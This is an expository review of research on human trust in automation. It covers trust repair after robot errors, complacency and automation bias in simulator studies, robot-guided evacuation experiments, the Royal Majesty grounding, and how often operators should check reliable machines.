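The comparison also leaves out what the operator could learn by trying the automatic pump. Suppose the operator believes there is a 60 percent chance that the fault persists. The automatic pump would then score 72 on average, so manual control, at 75, is better for the next run, and an operator who compares trust with self-confidence one run at a time will never try automatic. Yet a single run on automatic would reveal whether the pump works. If it is still faulty, the operator loses 15 points on that run and goes back to manual. If it works, the operator gains 15 points on that run and on every later one.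 With only two runs left, the expected gain is 0.4 × 30, or 12 points, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 15, or 9. The test is therefore worthwhile even then, and becomes more so the longer the plant will run.

This argument applies only when a failed test would do little harm. It is reasonable to risk spoiling a batch of milk to find out whether the automation has recovered, but a pilot should not test a doubtful autopilot during a landing. In dangerous work, it would be better to run the test in a simulator, on the ground or during a quiet part of the flight.

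Manual control may not be an option when the workload is high. Raeth and Reising estimate that flying the whole mission of an F-15E, which normally has a crew of two, would put a lone pilot's workload at 160 percent, so the pilot would have to leave some tasks to the automation even without trusting it. They acknowledge that their model does not reduce performance when the pilot takes on too much. It can therefore predict how far a pilot will go back to manual control, but not how doing so will affect performance.

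Lee, Gore and Campbell found in 1999 that drivers who had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves had a higher workload. Lee and See call this a double bind. The rule about trust and self-confidence considers only the difference between the two, so it would treat these drivers like people who trust both the signs and themselves, even though those people can be comfortable with either choice and these drivers with neither.

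Patton notes that people working with automation are often less accurate than the automation would be alone, because they reject correct recommendations. But a period of manual control can have benefits that appear only afterward. In a flight simulation that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996, an automated display monitored the engines while participants did other tasks. Giving the monitoring back to participants for ten minutes made them substantially better at detecting later failures of the automation.

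People also stay in manual control for reasons other than distrust. Kirlik showed in 1993 that setting up and engaging automation can take more effort than it saves, so even a person who fully trusts it can have good reason to do the job by hand. In an emergency, there may be no time to engage it. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh therefore proposed in 2000 that automation should have final authority over decisions that must be made too quickly for a person to hand them over.

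## Can explanations and apologies restore trust?

An operator who takes over from a failed machine may never see it work again, so good performance alone cannot restore that operator's trust. Designers have therefore tried apologies and explanations, an approach researchers call trust repair. For example, a warehouse robot can apologise for fetching the wrong box, and a chatbot can explain why it misread a question.

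Explanations and apologies can restore trust, but only slightly. A 2025 meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan combined 22 experiments on robots, with 3,763 participants. Attempts to repair trust had a statistically significant but small effect, and apologies and explanations worked best. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Esterwood calling the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

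The meta-analysis covers only experiments that compared trying to repair trust with not trying. The comparison matters because trust usually recovers by itself once a machine works again. A robot might fail, apologise and then do ten jobs correctly. Without a similar robot that doesn't apologise, a researcher will credit the apology with the recovery that the ten jobs produced.

A small average effect can also hide repairs that help in some settings and harm trust in others. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted earlier studies of robot apologies. Three found that apologies repaired trust, three found that they did not, and one found that they made things worse.

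### What each message is meant to change

Most experiments test four kinds of repair, adopted from research on trust between people. The examples below come from a 2021 experiment with 164 participants, described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof*.

| Repair | What the robot says | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | The person sees regret and forgives the mistake |
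| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | The person blames another cause |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | The person understands the failure better |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | The person expects better performance in future |

An apology mainly concerns the robot's intentions, while a denial defends its ability. If trust in a machine rests mostly on its competence, as in the milk plant, an apology should make little difference, because it doesn't make the robot any better at reading serial numbers. People may respond differently if they believe the robot has something like a mind.

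Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested with 400 people whether beliefs about a robot's mind matter when it tries to repair trust. They reasoned that regret is convincing only from something that can feel, and a promise only from something that can form intentions. Before the task, participants answered 11 questions about the robot's capacity for experience and six about its capacity to act on intentions. Esterwood and Robert concluded that these beliefs matter for apologies and denials. They had expected the same of promises but did not include them in their conclusion.

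*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) takes another approach to the conflicting results, drawing on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people either weigh the content of a message or respond to superficial cues. An operator with time to think might judge an explanation on its merits, while a busy one might notice only that the machine apologized.

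Part of the disagreement may come from studies using the same labels for different things. According to *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, an apology can have up to six parts, including an explanation, an offer of repair and a promise that the failure will not happen again. One laboratory's apology can therefore include what another calls an explanation. The "explanation" in the table also gives little information, since the robot admits that the serial number was wrong but doesn't say why it chose that box or which boxes it will get wrong next.

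### Three mistakes in a warehouse

In the experiment with 400 people, each participant worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, one at a time, and the participant compared the serial number on each box with the number on a screen. Participants earned a point for approving a correct box or rejecting a wrong one, and lost a point for a wrong decision. The highest scorers received a $5 bonus.

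The robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each mistake, it apologised to one group of 80 people, denied the mistake to another and promised a third that it would do better. A fourth group worked with a robot that made the same mistakes but said nothing about them, and a fifth with a robot that made none. Participants rated their trust before each mistake and again after the mistake and any apology, denial or promise.

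Esterwood and Robert also studied repeated mistakes in a 240-person experiment that added explanations to the other three repairs. After three mistakes, none of the four repairs had fully restored how trustworthy participants found the robot. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), Robert says this supports the adage "three strikes and you're out".

The evidence doesn't fully support the adage. In the 400-person version, the robot was right 70 percent of the time, slightly below the break-even range of 72 to 76 percent in the picture-recognition experiment, so trust should have gradually fallen whatever the robot said. To show that people stop forgiving after a third mistake, researchers would need to follow that mistake with a long run of correct boxes and see whether trust stayed low.

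Fully restoring trust would also have been a strange goal, because someone who has watched a robot get three boxes out of ten wrong has good reason to trust it less than they did at the start.

Attentive participants also lost nothing when the robot failed, because they earned the same point for spotting a wrong box as for approving a correct one. Apologies might matter more, or seem more insulting, when a failure loses someone money or an afternoon's work.

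### Repairs that backfire

A promise creates a new expectation that the machine may fail to meet. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a second failure reduced trust more when the robot had responded to the first with a promise than when it had not responded.

Higher expectations could produce this result even if people don't resent the broken promise. Suppose a person expects the robot to succeed 70 percent of the time, and a promise raises that to 85. If a failure lowers the expectation by a tenth, trust falls by 8.5 points after the promise and by 7 points without it. The person who heard the promise still ends up with more trust, at 76.5 rather than 63. A steeper fall therefore does not prove that the promise left people with less trust than making no promise would have. They would end up with less only if they also held the broken promise against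 the robot.

The warehouse robot promised to get the right box "next time", and each time the next box was correct. It literally kept its promise, but few people would say a robot had improved if it failed again two boxes later.

In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), people felt more discomfort when a robot denied a failure than when it apologised or offered compensation. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small online experiment with 37 participants, people found AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from their errors than agents that blamed others.

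Bai and Chen's *When Robots Say No* (2025) compared explanations for a robot's failures in a navigation task. Attributing the failure to external factors repaired trust the most, and attributing it to a lack of integrity repaired it the least.

These findings are compatible if people care whether the excuse is true. In the warehouse, participants could see that the serial numbers did not match, so the denial was plainly false. A robot that blames a blocked corridor may be right, and failing in a blocked corridor is little evidence of how well it will navigate an open one. A false excuse gives people a second reason for distrust, because both the robot's statements and its choice of boxes are unreliable.

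Explanations restore trust less well after deliberate choices than after errors. In experiments with human and robotic partners, *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored people's belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice restored only their belief in its ability. This makes sense, since explaining a choice confirms that the partner acted deliberately and might do so again. People responded to human and robotic partners in the same way.

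A robot's actions may restore trust better than its statements do. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly broke participants' trust during an online task. Compensation was the most effective repair, increasing both trust and willingness to work with the robot again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a study in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to fix its mistake, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. An attempted fix gives people some evidence of what the robot can do.

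### When to apologise

An apology or promise may work better if it comes when people next have to decide whether to trust the machine. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had a robot make a mistake while guiding people through a simulated office. An emergency then began, and people had to choose whether to follow the robot out. The robot apologised, promised to do better or gave additional reasons to trust it. These messages helped when the robot gave them during the emergency, but not straight after the mistake.

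Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should A Robot Apologize*, again found that a delayed attempt to repair trust worked better than an early one, and they looked for the reason. Attention seemed to strongly influence whether people followed the robot. A person who hears an apology and then walks through several more rooms may have stopped thinking about it by the time the alarm goes off. Without an emergency, participants' choices looked nearly random, so the advantage of waiting may not extend to calmer situations.

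The later message was more effective in both evacuation studies. That casts doubt on the reading in *When Robots Say No*, which treats the evacuation result as a reason to explain a failure while it is happening instead of afterwards.

*Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), however, reports that people trusted an AI assistant more when it admitted its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust. Participants built LEGO cars with guidance from a large language model chatbot that sometimes made mistakes. Early admissions tended to work better than late ones.

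The difference probably depends on what people could do with the message. Someone who learns at once that an instruction was wrong can move one brick, but ten steps later they may have to take the car apart. In the evacuation, the robot had already made its mistake, and people only had to decide whether to follow the robot. An early admission is useful while the error can still cause trouble, and a reminder is useful just before the next decision, so a designer can provide both.

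In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) compared human-like and more technical repairs after a chatbot misunderstood people or failed to understand them at all. An apology, an explanation of the particular error and a set of alternative options each led to more trust than no repair, but asking the user questions did not. The effect of the apology did not differ significantly from that of the technical repairs, so a chatbot may not need to imitate remorse to regain trust.

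*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of 162 people, found that participants generally preferred explanatory apologies to rote or empathic ones. They had trouble agreeing on the right apology for hallucinations, in which a chatbot invents false information. Since every version included an apology, the study measured which one people preferred, not how much trust any of them restored.

### Explaining before and after a failure

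The best-known evidence for explanations comes from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In its three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier.

The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Those who were told trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

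The explanation covered the kind of errors the aid might make. Unlike an apology for a particular mistake, such an explanation can come before anything goes wrong and make the first failure less surprising. This may be why trust barely fell among the drivers in Kraus and colleagues' experiment who knew why their automated car might stop.

An explanation after a failure has to change what people conclude from an error they have already seen. In the earlier example of an aid that could be either good or mediocre, one error lowered its expected reliability from 80 to 75 percent. If an explanation convinces the user that either aid would have gotten this slide wrong, the error gives no evidence about which aid it is, and the expected reliability stays at 80 percent.

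That reasoning is sound only if the explanation is true, and an explanation is easier to check when it is given before an error. If the designer says in advance that shadows cause the aid to make mistakes, users can watch whether its errors occur in shadow. After an error, someone could find a feature to blame in almost any slide. But designers cannot warn users about a fault they did not foresee.

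It is hard to say whether explaining a failure before or after it happens protects trust better, because the studies differed in more than timing. The car's drivers also practised the stop, and the explanations in the robot experiments were much less detailed than those in the soldier studies. A fair test would give one group an explanation before the failure, a second group the same explanation afterwards, and a third group none.

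### Should a repair raise trust at all?

In the warehouse, the apologetic robot and the silent one picked exactly the same boxes, so performance can't explain any difference in their users' trust. An apology that raises trust improves calibration if people would otherwise have trusted the robot too little, but it produces overtrust if their trust was already about right. Trust ratings rise in both cases, so the rise alone doesn't show whether calibration improved.

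Much of the research treats more trust as the goal. Peters and Scharlau object that AI systems make mistakes, so researchers should study people's ability to review AI advice critically, and to distrust it, just as much. De Visser and colleagues argued in 2020 that robots should sometimes lower people's trust, which they called "trust dampening", as well as repair it.

An invented version of the soldier task shows what is at stake. Of 100 slides, 80 are clear and 20 are full of shadows. The user alone is right on 80 percent of both kinds. A good aid is right on 95 percent of the clear slides and half of the shadowy ones. A poor aid is right on 75 percent of the clear slides and 40 percent of the shadowy ones. The user's strategy determines how many of the 100 decisions are correct:

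| The user's strategy | With the good aid | With the poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 80 | 80 |
| Follow the aid on every slide | 86 | 68 |
| Follow it only on clear slides | 92 | 76 |

If an apology persuades someone to follow the aid again, they make six more correct decisions when the aid is good and 12 fewer when it is poor. An explanation about shadows can do better, because the user learns when to ignore the aid. But with the poor aid, even a user who applies the explanation perfectly does worse than one who ignores the aid completely. Users need to know how often an aid fails as well as why. The students who relied on aids that weren't reliable enough had a good explanation of the errors, and may have mistaken it for evidence that errors were rare.

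### Showing people how good the machine is

Telling people a machine's error rate can raise their trust in it regardless of how high the rate is. In an experiment on an automated target recognition system, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that people who knew the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who did not, and trusted it equally whether the rate was low or high.

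Equal trust may have been justified, because the researchers kept the system's overall reliability constant, so more false alarms meant fewer misses. A single trust rating could also easily hide opposite changes in how far people trusted the system when it sounded an alarm and when it stayed silent. The result does show that candour itself can be reassuring, since the people who knew the rate had no better machine than those who did not.

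There is stronger evidence that feedback on performance improves calibration. In the soldier experiments, feedback made people rely more on a superior aid. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* reports that continuous feedback in these experiments eliminated disuse, even among people who never saw the aid's individual decisions.

Users of a poor aid could have learned from the same feedback to rely on themselves, which they would not learn from an apology. But giving this feedback requires knowing the right answers, which is easy in an experiment and often impossible at work. A doctor, for example, may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct.

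Displaying the machine's confidence can help users before anyone knows the answer. In the invented soldier task, an aid that showed 95 percent confidence on clear slides and 50 percent on shadowy ones would let users choose the best strategy without having to recognise a troublesome shadow. If they knew only that the good aid was right 86 percent of the time overall, users who were right 80 percent of the time would follow it on every slide.

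McGuirl and Sarter tested a display of this kind in 2006 with thirty instructor pilots in a flight simulator. An aid advised the pilots on dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

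The value of such a display depends on the accuracy of its numbers. A machine that reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time will encourage overtrust just when users have decided to depend on it. People can learn to correct for this if they find out how each case turned out, as Li and Steyvers' participants did with an overconfident AI. Even an accurate display does not ensure good use. People in the signal-classification experiment used their aid inefficiently even though it showed how certain it was.

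## Why do people sometimes keep trusting a system that fails?

A failure lowers trust in a machine only if the user notices it and blames the machine for it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found that people missed some failures while they were designing an experiment with a robot that guides people through a virtual maze. One version of the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again. Some people in the pilot study followed it for more than 15 minutes before realising that it had failed. Another version got stuck against a wall close to the exit, and people did not realise anything had gone wrong. The team had to choose more obvious failures.

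People may keep trusting a system even after they notice a failure, if they think something else caused it. In the milk plant, the operator sets the heater by hand. If the pump delivers too little milk and the batch burns, she may blame her own heater setting and keep trusting the pump.

### How trust can hide failures

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), describe a loop that can keep trust high. When an aid gives good advice, its user trusts it more and eventually puts less effort into checking it. If nothing bad happens, the saved effort encourages the user to check even less. Errors then become easy to miss, and a missed error doesn't reduce trust. When the user does notice a failure, trust falls, and the user checks more and catches more of the later errors.

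High trust can sustain itself, much as distrust does when operators stop using a machine. Missed errors can make a machine look much more reliable than it is. If an aid is right in 56 percent of cases, and its user catches only a third of its errors and counts everything else as a success, the aid appears right about 85 percent of the time. If the user caught four out of five errors, it would appear right about 65 percent of the time.

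### Missed failures in simulated flight

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the classic evidence on complacency. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those.

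The automated routine detected either 14 of every 16 malfunctions (high reliability) or 9 of every 16 (low reliability). Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others. Participants with the alternating routine caught 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33 percent for those with a constant routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

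People seem to have stopped paying attention to a routine whose behaviour never changed, and to have focused on steering and fuel instead. The number of failures does not explain this result, because the two constant routines missed 2 and 7 of every 16 malfunctions, while the alternating one missed 4.5 on average, halfway between them. The malfunctions were not hard to see either, since people detected them very efficiently when they had nothing else to do.

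Later experiments ruled out some simple explanations. Experienced pilots showed the same weakness, so it was not limited to novices. Twelve people still monitored a constant routine poorly and a variable one well when the automated task was moved to the centre of the display, so people had not missed failures merely because the gauges were off to one side.

Real automation fails far less often than these routines did, so in 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would notice a single failure in a session. People were more likely to miss it when it came late in the session than early. A rare failure is thus hardest to catch after a long period of good performance, which is when it is most likely to happen in practice.

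Detection rates alone do not show that trust caused people to miss failures. People who scored as prone to complacency on the questionnaire by Singh and colleagues caught far more failures than others, when they should have missed more if a trusting attitude made people careless. The flight experiments are good evidence that people monitor steady automation poorly while they are busy, but weaker evidence that trust is the reason.

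### Following wrong advice

People tend to rely on a decision aid's advice instead of looking properly at the available information, which Mosier and Skitka called "automation bias" in 1996. When a user follows wrong advice, researchers call the mistake a commission error.

Skilled people also follow automated advice when it is wrong. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail of a simulated aircraft. Aids that diagnosed the problem improved their decisions when the diagnosis was right. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended what to do. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) likewise found that an aid for air traffic control increased accuracy when it was correct and errors when it was not.

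*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives the most detailed account of how this happens, based on two experiments. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm sounded and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid offered a diagnosis. To check it, the student clicked on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each showed a reading for ten seconds. Most faults took two to four readings to confirm. The experimenters warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

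In the first experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students who worked without an aid misjudged the same fault.

### One early mistake

The second experiment tested how good and bad experiences with the aid affect trust, checking and errors. It had 88 students in four equal groups. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before making a critical mistake at the end. For half of the students in each case, it had also made a mistake at the very beginning. These are the numbers who followed the wrong advice at the end:

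| | No early mistake | Early mistake |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students who had already seen the aid fail, 2 of 44 followed it into an error, compared with 9 of 44 who had not. They also checked more, looking at 97.4 percent of the readings they needed in the longer sessions, compared with 92.0 percent for the other students.

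The early mistake sharply reduced trust, which then slowly recovered but never reached the other group's level. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. This estimate is partly guesswork, because the students' last rating before the second failure came after only 15. Checking stayed at nearly 100 percent even as trust came back, so a single failure can have a more lasting effect on what people do than on what they say about the machine. This is a good reason to let trainees see an aid fail before they depend on it.

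The results support only half of the proposed feedback. Noticing a failure clearly made people more careful, but there is little sign that good performance made them steadily less careful. Trust rose over the first three blocks among students who had seen no failure, but their checking did not decline significantly. They also made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, and if anything slightly fewer. In the first experiment, students did check less over time, though they dropped only readings that were useful but not necessary. Perhaps two hours is too short for carelessness to develop, or people decide early on how much to check a machine and change their minds only when it fails.

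### Looking without seeing

In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading that contradicted it. In the second, 5 of the 11 who followed it had done so. These students had checked the advice, so complacency in the usual sense cannot explain their mistake.

The experimenters stopped the second simulation right after the decision and asked the students what the readings had shown. Four of these five students could not answer correctly, compared with only four of the 77 who had rejected the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people check information without paying attention to what they find. Only one student knew about the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

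The first experiment gives this some support. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had while the aid was right, and those who missed it did not. But noticing the contradiction may have led students to spend more time, rather than the other way around.

Three of the four students who answered wrongly said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. They may have read the number carelessly and filled in what they expected, or read it properly and later remembered it in a way that fitted their decision. Five people are too few to tell which happened. Either way, the check could not reduce their trust, because they ended up believing that the reading agreed with the aid.

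### The robot in the smoke

People sometimes follow a machine even after it has obviously failed. Robinette, Li and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room. For half of them, it performed badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. While each participant filled in a survey with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm.

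When each participant opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost. "We didn't expect 100 percent of people would," Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor for its article *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

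The team then tried worse failures on small numbers of people. In one version, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. People questioned this instruction, and only some obeyed it, but most still did not leave the way they had come in.

The maze experiments by the same laboratory had the opposite result. Participants decided before each of two rounds whether to use the robot as a guide. A good robot found the exit within 30 seconds. A poor one took 90 seconds or led the person to a corner with no exit and stopped. After poor guidance, the share of people who said they trusted the robot dropped by 53 percent, and most of those who no longer trusted it chose to go without it. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), an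 earlier account of the experiments, reported a similar drop, 50 percent, in a simulated emergency.

Georgia Tech's explanation is that people under time pressure came to see the robot in the smoke as an authority figure. But the two experiments differed in other ways. The robot in the maze failed at the same job it was about to do again, while the one in the building failed to find a conference room. That is weaker evidence about whether it knows the emergency exits, especially if it is labeled as a robot for guiding people out. Maze participants also chose calmly between rounds, whereas those in the building had seconds to respond to a robot pointing the way.

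People may have followed the robot without trusting it. They may have doubted that the smoke was dangerous, or assumed that a university would not let them come to harm. Someone who believed that both exits were safe would have seen no risk in following the robot.

The finding is also less certain than its fame suggests. Even when 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that has performed badly, the true share who would follow it could be as low as about 75 percent. Independent evidence is scarce. In his 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner found only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot and human participants outside his own group's work. That robot influenced about 12 percent of the evacuees. As far as Wagner's summary shows, it hadn't failed beforehand, so the experiment was not a replication. But it suggests that people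 in a real building may pay much less attention to a robot than lone volunteers do.

One likely reason people keep following a failing robot in an emergency is that they have nobody else to follow. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) points out that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them in a calm, orderly way. A participant alone in a corridor with a robot has no crowd to follow. People have also complied with faulty robots outside evacuations. Robinette and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and others in which people carried out a robot's odd requests despite its errors.

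### The Royal Majesty

The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overlooked a GPS failure for more than a day, despite many signs of it. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. The cable to its GPS antenna came loose within an hour of departure, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident.

Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind and current, which were pushing the ship sideways. The autopilot treated these estimates as real satellite positions and steered by them. On the evening of 10 June, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The fault had lasted about 34 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See give. Nobody was hurt,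 but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had several chances to discover the error:

| Available cue | Why it did not reduce trust |
|---|---|
| The receiver chirped for about a second, then displayed "DR" (for dead reckoning) in small letters | The sound soon stopped, and the officers did not notice the letters |
| A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position | The officers regarded it as a backup and did not compare the two |
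| The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour | They took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the ship always appeared to be on course |
| The ship should have passed a series of buoys | The first officer on watch mistook another buoy for the one he expected, and the next officer did not see his but reported that he had |
| Lookouts saw unexpected lights and, later, blue and white water ahead | The officer on watch did not change course |

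The crew checked the ship's position often, but they checked it against the receiver that had failed. Repeated plots from a faulty receiver are no better evidence than a single plot, but each one looks to an officer like another success. The autopilot had a similar weakness. It compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning, and the two agreed because neither now included the effects of wind and current.

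People can keep trusting a failing instrument by blaming another one when the two disagree. When the second officer could not find the buoy he expected, he had evidence that the ship was in the wrong place. But the GPS receiver showed the ship on course, so he supposed that the radar, which was working, had failed to pick up the buoy. The more he trusted the receiver, the more reasonable it seemed to blame the radar.

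Nobody measured the officers' trust, so this account infers it from what they did and later told investigators. One popular remedy is to have machines signal their own malfunctions. Robinette, Li and colleagues concluded that imperfect robots must "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". The ship's receiver did signal its malfunction, but only with a one-second sound and two small letters, which were not clear enough.

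### When is it right to check less?

Someone who rarely checks a reliable machine may be checking it at the right rate, which Moray called "eutactic" monitoring. Moray argued in 2003 that researchers cannot prove complacency just by showing that operators miss failures. Operators have other things to look at, and even a perfect monitor will miss a fault that comes and goes between two looks. To prove complacency, researchers must show that operators look less often than they should.

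A simple model shows what the right rate depends on. Suppose each check costs $c$, faults occur $\lambda$ times an hour, and a fault costs $d$ for every hour until a check reveals it. If the operator checks every $T$ hours, a fault goes unnoticed for $T/2$ hours on average, so the total cost per hour is about

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda\, d\, T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda d}}$$

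If an operator loses 1 point for each check and 200 points for each hour a fault goes unnoticed, and faults happen once in 100 hours, the operator should check once an hour. If faults happen only once in 400 hours, every two hours is enough. So it makes sense to check a machine less often as it proves reliable. But an operator who checks every hour has a five in six chance of missing a fault that lasts only ten minutes.

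The objection is a strong one against the flight experiments. When monitoring was the only task, people could watch the gauges without neglecting anything else, and they did it well. When they also had to steer, each look at the gauges took attention away from steering. People also have good reason to check an aid more often when its reliability keeps changing, because they need to find out how well it is working at the moment. Rare checks are harder to justify for the routine that consistently missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions. But nobody can say how often people should have looked without knowing how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a steering error.

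Manzey and colleagues tried to meet the objection by working out which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis. This is a better standard than counting missed failures, but it only defines a complete check and doesn't show that one is always worth the effort. After 20 correct diagnoses in a row, a student with other tasks waiting might reasonably skip a reading. The same reasoning doesn't justify the students who looked at a reading without taking it in, because they spent time on a check and gained nothing from it, however often they should have been checking.

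An experiment could separate complacency from a sensible decision to check less by fixing the penalties for checking and for missing a fault, and telling people at the start how often the machine fails. The experimenter could then calculate the best rate of checking and compare it with how often people actually check. If the penalty for a missed fault were four times as large, a good monitor would check twice as often. People who already knew the failure rate would have no reason to check less over time, so a gradual decline would be a sign of complacency. Without that information, the same decline could mean that they were learning how reliable the machine is.

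On the Royal Majesty, comparing the GPS receiver with Loran-C would fairly clearly have been worth the time. Each check would have taken an officer about a minute. If that minute was worth $7, the checks would have broken even by preventing one $7 million grounding per million checks. At one check an hour, a million checks would take more than a century.

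## Do the laboratory findings hold on the road, at work and with AI assistants?

The officers of the Royal Majesty were professionals on a real voyage. Most people in the experiments were students or paid volunteers who worked with a simulated machine for a few hours and could lose at most a small bonus.

The biggest difference between laboratory studies and everyday use may be how long people spend with the automation. Lee and Moray's 60 trials of six minutes add up to six hours, which is long for this kind of research. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent (an AI program that writes, edits and runs software on a user's behalf), spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), a simulator study, lists similar limitations: people may behave differently in a real car,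 the participants had no experience with advanced safety features, and researchers would have to follow drivers over time to see how their trust changes.

Machines also change while people are using them. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026), from the company that runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, compares AI coding tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing its shape and weight. If last month's version worked well, that is only weak evidence that this month's will. After an update, a sensible user would therefore rely less on past experience, and one failure should lower trust more than it would have before the update.

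### Owners and newspaper readers

Some Tesla drivers keep trusting their car's automation after it has made them feel unsafe. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, attributes this to how easily they could take over and how relaxed the system made their driving. Their trust is reasonable if they are relying on the car with themselves as a backup. But they can only be a backup if they are watching the road, and busy people in the flight simulations were poor at monitoring automation that usually worked.

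We cannot tell from accounts like these whether trust fell at the time and later recovered, or never fell. An owner who gave up on the system after a fright would probably be missing from the study. *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020) put drivers in real traffic in a car that steered itself, but did not follow them over months of use. To measure recovery, researchers would have to ask the same owners about their trust repeatedly, starting before the first failure and continuing even with those who switch the system off.

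Public opinion about automated cars rests on different evidence from an owner's trust. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Most people who heard about it had never ridden in such a car. An owner has made hundreds of trips, nearly all uneventful, while a newspaper reader learns about the crash and nothing about the trips that went well. In the earlier example from the Beta model, the same failure lowered a newcomer's trust by 30 points and a veteran's by about one. If the model applies to news, a crash should lower the public's trust far more than that of people who use the automation every week.

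A survey before and after a crash can test this only if it separates owners from everyone else. The public may also regain trust differently from the operators at the milk plant, who did so by watching the pump work. Newspapers rarely report safe trips, so public trust may return only as people forget the crash or try an automated car themselves.

When one machine performs badly or behaves harmfully, people may also trust other machines less. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In another, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and they generalized less when the wrongdoer was human.

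The two road studies do not show whether a failure lowers drivers' trust more than a success raises it, or how fast trust recovers. Drivers take over on real roads, as they did in the simulators, but the Tesla users seem to have treated a takeover as a brief correction rather than the start of a lasting return to manual control.

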